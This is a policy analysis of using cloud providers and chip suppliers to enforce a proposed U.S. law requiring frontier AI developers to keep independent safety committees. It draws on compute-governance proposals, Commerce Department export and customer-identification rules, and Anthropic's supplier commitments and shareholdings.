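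## Cloud and chip access as the enforcer

A frontier developer can operate without a stock exchange listing or federal contracts, but not without computing power. It needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a model, and more to serve the model to customers. Many developers rent these chips from cloud companies. Congress could forbid those companies from supplying any frontier developer that has no independent safety committee.

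### Why computing power

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to regulate than the other things an AI developer needs. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their owner can shut a user out, and the computing each user consumes can be counted. A few companies make the best chips, and not many more run data centres large enough for frontier training.

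Cloud companies already meter their customers' usage to bill them, so they can easily identify the biggest customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any training run above 10^26 calculations. At the time, a run that size needed tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips for about three months, and very few customers could have afforded one.

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half of its revenue.

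### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Banks must verify who their clients are, a duty known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the same duty for companies that rent out AI chips, which then had no obligation to check whom they were serving. One of Egan and Heim's main concerns was that Chinese companies could still rent the best chips through the cloud, even though the United States had restricted exports of those chips to them in October 2022.

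Egan and Heim wanted the government and the industry to agree on a threshold of computing use. Cloud providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report any who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and seek similar rules abroad. They preferred this to banning more chip sales because a provider can suspend a customer at any time, while a seller cannot recall an exported chip.

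Heim and colleagues took the idea further the next year, proposing that providers also help protect models from theft, check some of what developers reported about their work, and refuse computing power to those that broke the rules. They were thinking of developers that trained a model without a licence or without notifying the government. They did not discuss board committees, but their review of what providers can technically do is still useful for a committee mandate.

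| Task | Could a provider do it in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Suspend a customer's account | Yes, providers do this routinely |
| Measure how much computing a customer uses | Yes |
| Tell large-scale training from serving | Probably |
| Confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test | Not without seeing its code or data |
| Block one model and leave the customer's others running | Not without seeing its code or data |

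Some newer chips can keep a customer's work secret from the data centre's owner and still produce proof of what the customer ran. Such chips might one day let a developer prove that it ran a test, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use.

A provider therefore cannot tell whether a safety committee has approved the model that a developer is serving. But unlike an exchange, it can probably see when a large training run begins. If the law required the committee to approve such runs in advance, the provider could check whether the approval was dated before the run began.

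### Customer identification rules

The Commerce Department soon drafted a rule along these lines, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 29 January 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that used their services to train a large AI model. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the Commerce Secretary could also prohibit customers from certain foreign jurisdictions or set conditions on them.

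Each provider would need a customer identification programme and would have to certify to Commerce every year that it had reviewed and updated the programme (Clifford Chance, 2024). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* lists failure to file the certification among the violations that could bring civil or criminal penalties. The industry association i2Coalition (2024) objected that the draft did not coherently define the services it covered or make clear what an adequate programme would involve.

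Nearly three years later, there is no sign that Commerce has adopted or withdrawn the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the reason for the reports on AI training.

Even if Commerce revived the proposal, it would not help enforce a committee mandate on American developers, because it covers only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues point out that the emergency powers behind it apply to dealings with foreigners. They also note that the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to get reports from American developers, lets the government demand information but does not create a lasting system of checks. Congress would have to pass a new law before a provider had any duty to cut off Anthropic or OpenAI.

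### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A rule that does make suppliers responsible for a data centre's customers took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it repeated that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

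The new rule controls the chips instead of the rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

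"Significant" means more than 12 million points on Commerce's scale of chip performance. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run needs. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips.

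Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder to get more chips.

Like Rule 10A-3, this rule passes a government policy down a chain of private companies. Commerce controls the chip seller, the seller has to find out about the data centre, and the data centre has to know its customers. The seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions, because export law treats wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Commerce has also made customer checks a condition of individual licences. Since January 2026, it has considered some chip sales to China case by case, but only with safeguards that include customer checks and controls on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

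The November rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to say how well suppliers will police it. It depends on where a company is headquartered, which outsiders can usually establish. A committee mandate would need a criterion that is equally easy to check.

### How a committee condition would work

A public register could serve that purpose. Suppose Congress set a threshold of computing use that only frontier developers reach. The scheme could then work as follows:

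1. The developer files a certificate with Commerce that names the members of its safety committee and confirms their independence and powers. Commerce checks it and adds the developer to the register.
2. Before a provider supplies more computing than the threshold, it verifies the customer's identity and looks it up in the register. Each year it certifies to Commerce that it has done this for every large customer.
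3. Before a large training run, the developer gives the provider the committee's dated approval.
4. If the committee stops meeting the requirements, the developer tells Commerce, which marks the register and notifies every provider on the same day. The cure period begins.
5. If the developer misses the deadline, Commerce orders all its providers to start reducing its access. The developer can appeal to a panel with no ties to any provider.

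The providers would have much less discretion than an exchange, because Commerce would decide whether the committee complied. They would also have to act together. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different chips at different cloud companies, so if only one provider cut it off, it could move much of the work to the others. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer might also split a training run among several providers to stay below a threshold. To detect this, Commerce would need records from all of them in the same format.

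### What would happen to the developer's customers

Suddenly cutting off access, like suspending a licence, would harm the developer's customers, so the provider should restrict training first and serving customers last. The periods in the example below are illustrative.

| Time since the breach | What providers do | What the developer's customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Supply no extra capacity for training | Nothing |
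| 60 days | Stop large training runs | Nothing at first, but new models arrive later |
| 120 days | Supply no extra capacity for serving | Slower service at busy times |
| 180 days, after a hearing | Cut serving capacity by a tenth each month | They have to find another supplier, with essential users moving last |

Stopping the training runs puts the most pressure on the developer with the least harm to anyone else. But the provider has to be able to tell training from serving a model to users. Developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding its successes, and much of that work looks like serving. The law could require developers to declare which clusters they use for training and let inspectors check.

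The later steps would hurt the developer before they took effect, because many customers would start looking for another supplier as soon as Commerce announced a hearing. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing bills are fixed.

A complete cut-off would be an enormous penalty. Anthropic takes in about $5.6 billion a month at its third-quarter rate. If a serious committee cost it $2 billion, as in the earlier examples, a 36 percent chance of losing one month's revenue would be enough to make it comply. But a pause in training is a more believable threat, because the developer would know that officials would be very reluctant to punish a committee vacancy by switching off a service that hospitals use.

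### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus shows how closely a developer and its providers can depend on each other. The minimum payments in the table are from the amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The other details are from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

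| Supplier | Anthropic's spending commitment | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, offers up to $10 billion in further financing and makes the rival Gemini models |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Owns 14.6 percent and offers up to $15 billion in further financing |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Owns shares and buys Anthropic's models |
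| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Owns xAI, which makes the rival Grok models |

Anthropic owes the first three amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. The final prospectus reports total commitments by Anthropic of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.

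A committee law should specify whether a developer still owes these minimums while its providers are cutting it off. If the developer still owes them, the providers would lose little income by enforcing the law, so they would have one less reason to be lenient. The penalty would also be more severe, because the developer would have to pay for chips it cannot use.

The shareholdings would still be a problem. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, a 5 percent fall in its shares would cost Amazon about $11 billion and Google about $10 billion. An exchange that delists a company loses that company's fees and some trading, which is far less. Amazon and Google hold shares without general voting rights, but this does not reduce their exposure to a fall in the price.

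Unlike an exchange, a provider may also gain from being too strict. Google earns money when Anthropic does well, but Google's own models could win customers if Anthropic had to stop training. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. Heim and colleagues worried more about leniency. They thought closely linked companies would have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly antitrust action to limit such partnerships.

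SpaceX already has the power to cut off a competitor, Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from it. The agreement that SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 was worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and the companies have since expanded it. Either company can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX trains its own Grok 5 model at one of the sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic.

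In June SpaceX told the SEC that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that statement with later filings, which show that a single unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. Losing that revenue would probably hurt SpaceX, but because chips are scarce, any provider can replace a customer more easily than Nasdaq can replace a famous listing.

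### Developers with their own data centres

Google, SpaceX and Meta run their own data centres, so no outside provider can cut off the computing they already have. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use as if it were a sale to a customer, so that the company couldn't avoid the rules by labelling the use internal. But Google's cloud business would then have to refuse service to Google's own AI researchers. It would do so only if a government inspector were watching, which would make the inspector the enforcer.

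Congress could instead apply the condition to chip suppliers. Nvidia, for example, would have to stop delivering chips to SpaceX until SpaceX had a compliant committee. Google designs its own AI chips but relies on outside manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. The chips these companies already own would keep working, so cutting off new ones would limit their growth without interrupting any service, much as a ban on listing new shares would spare existing shareholders. That threat is believable, and it would hurt developers while they are racing to add capacity. But a developer with a large stock of chips could hold out for months, and smuggling or resale could weaken the chip ban.

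Chip suppliers have conflicts of interest too. Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm were among the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the IPO.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases computing equipment while partners provide the buildings and power and run the data centres. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies will still own most of its capacity, but many of them are landlords or equipment lessors. The law would therefore need to cover anyone who can switch the machines off, not only companies that call themselves cloud providers.

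A condition that covered only rented computing would be unfair as well as incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing, would need a safety committee to keep training, while Google and SpaceX could train without one and sell their spare capacity to someone else. If Congress enforces the mandate through computing access at all, it should apply the condition to both cloud and chip suppliers.

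### Moves abroad

Heim and colleagues thought such a scheme would need support from other countries, because developers could otherwise move their work to places with looser rules. An American law could cover American cloud companies wherever their data centres are. For foreign-owned data centres, Congress could copy the November rule and allow the supply of American chips only if the operator's customers have compliant committees. That rule already covers American chips built into foreign-made equipment.

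Moving abroad would be expensive for an established developer. Anthropic would still owe its three main cloud suppliers at least $276 billion over the next decade if it left, so it would pay for much of its computing twice. A new developer has no such commitments and could start abroad. It could also use Chinese chips, which American export law has much less power to control, though their supply and performance might be limited.

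The scheme could also drive away customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Foreign governments and companies may not want to depend on a cloud provider that reports to the U.S. government and can cut them off on its orders. A high threshold would exempt nearly all of them, but they would have to trust Congress not to lower it.

### The six questions

The answers to the six questions for a substitute enforcer depend on whether the developer rents its computing or owns it.

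| Question | Developer that rents | Developer with its own data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need what the gatekeeper controls? | Yes, every day | Yes, but only to grow |
| Can it get it elsewhere? | Not easily, if every provider must refuse | Not quickly, if every chip supplier must refuse |
| Can the gatekeeper see a breach? | It can see large training runs, but not how the committee works | No |
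| Does the gatekeeper have a reason to act? | Mixed, since it may be a supplier, investor and rival at once | Little, since it would lose a major customer |
| Are there lesser penalties? | Yes, from a freeze on new capacity upwards | Yes, smaller or later deliveries |
| Does someone supervise the gatekeeper? | Commerce could, with a new law | Commerce already does for exports, but not for domestic sales |

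Cloud and chip providers do better than an exchange or a government buyer on the first two questions, but worst on motive. The only reliable remedy is to give them no discretion. Providers could then carry out a licensing agency's orders and report when large training runs begin, while the agency's own examiners judged the committee.

### Power over competitors

If providers had discretion, a handful of companies could decide whether their competitors could train models. Suppose Anthropic's safety committee lost a member two weeks before a training run on Google's chips. If the law let Google judge whether the committee still met the requirements, Google could ask for more documents, wait for its lawyers and delay the run by a month. Anthropic would struggle to prove that Google had done this to protect Gemini, and a smaller developer might not dare to complain about its only supplier.

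Several safeguards would reduce the danger. A provider should need a written order from Commerce before it restricts a developer under the law, and should owe damages if it acts without one. The law should bar the provider's compliance staff from telling colleagues who build AI models what they learn about a customer's training. Once the developer cures the breach, the provider should have to restore the same capacity at the same price, even if another customer has since offered more.

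Even with these safeguards, the government could stop a developer's work altogether by issuing an order to every provider. The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use shows that officials may use such a power for reasons other than the law's purpose. A court should be able to review an order before providers reduce the capacity that serves existing customers. Training could remain on hold during the review, unless the judge found that the committee probably complied.
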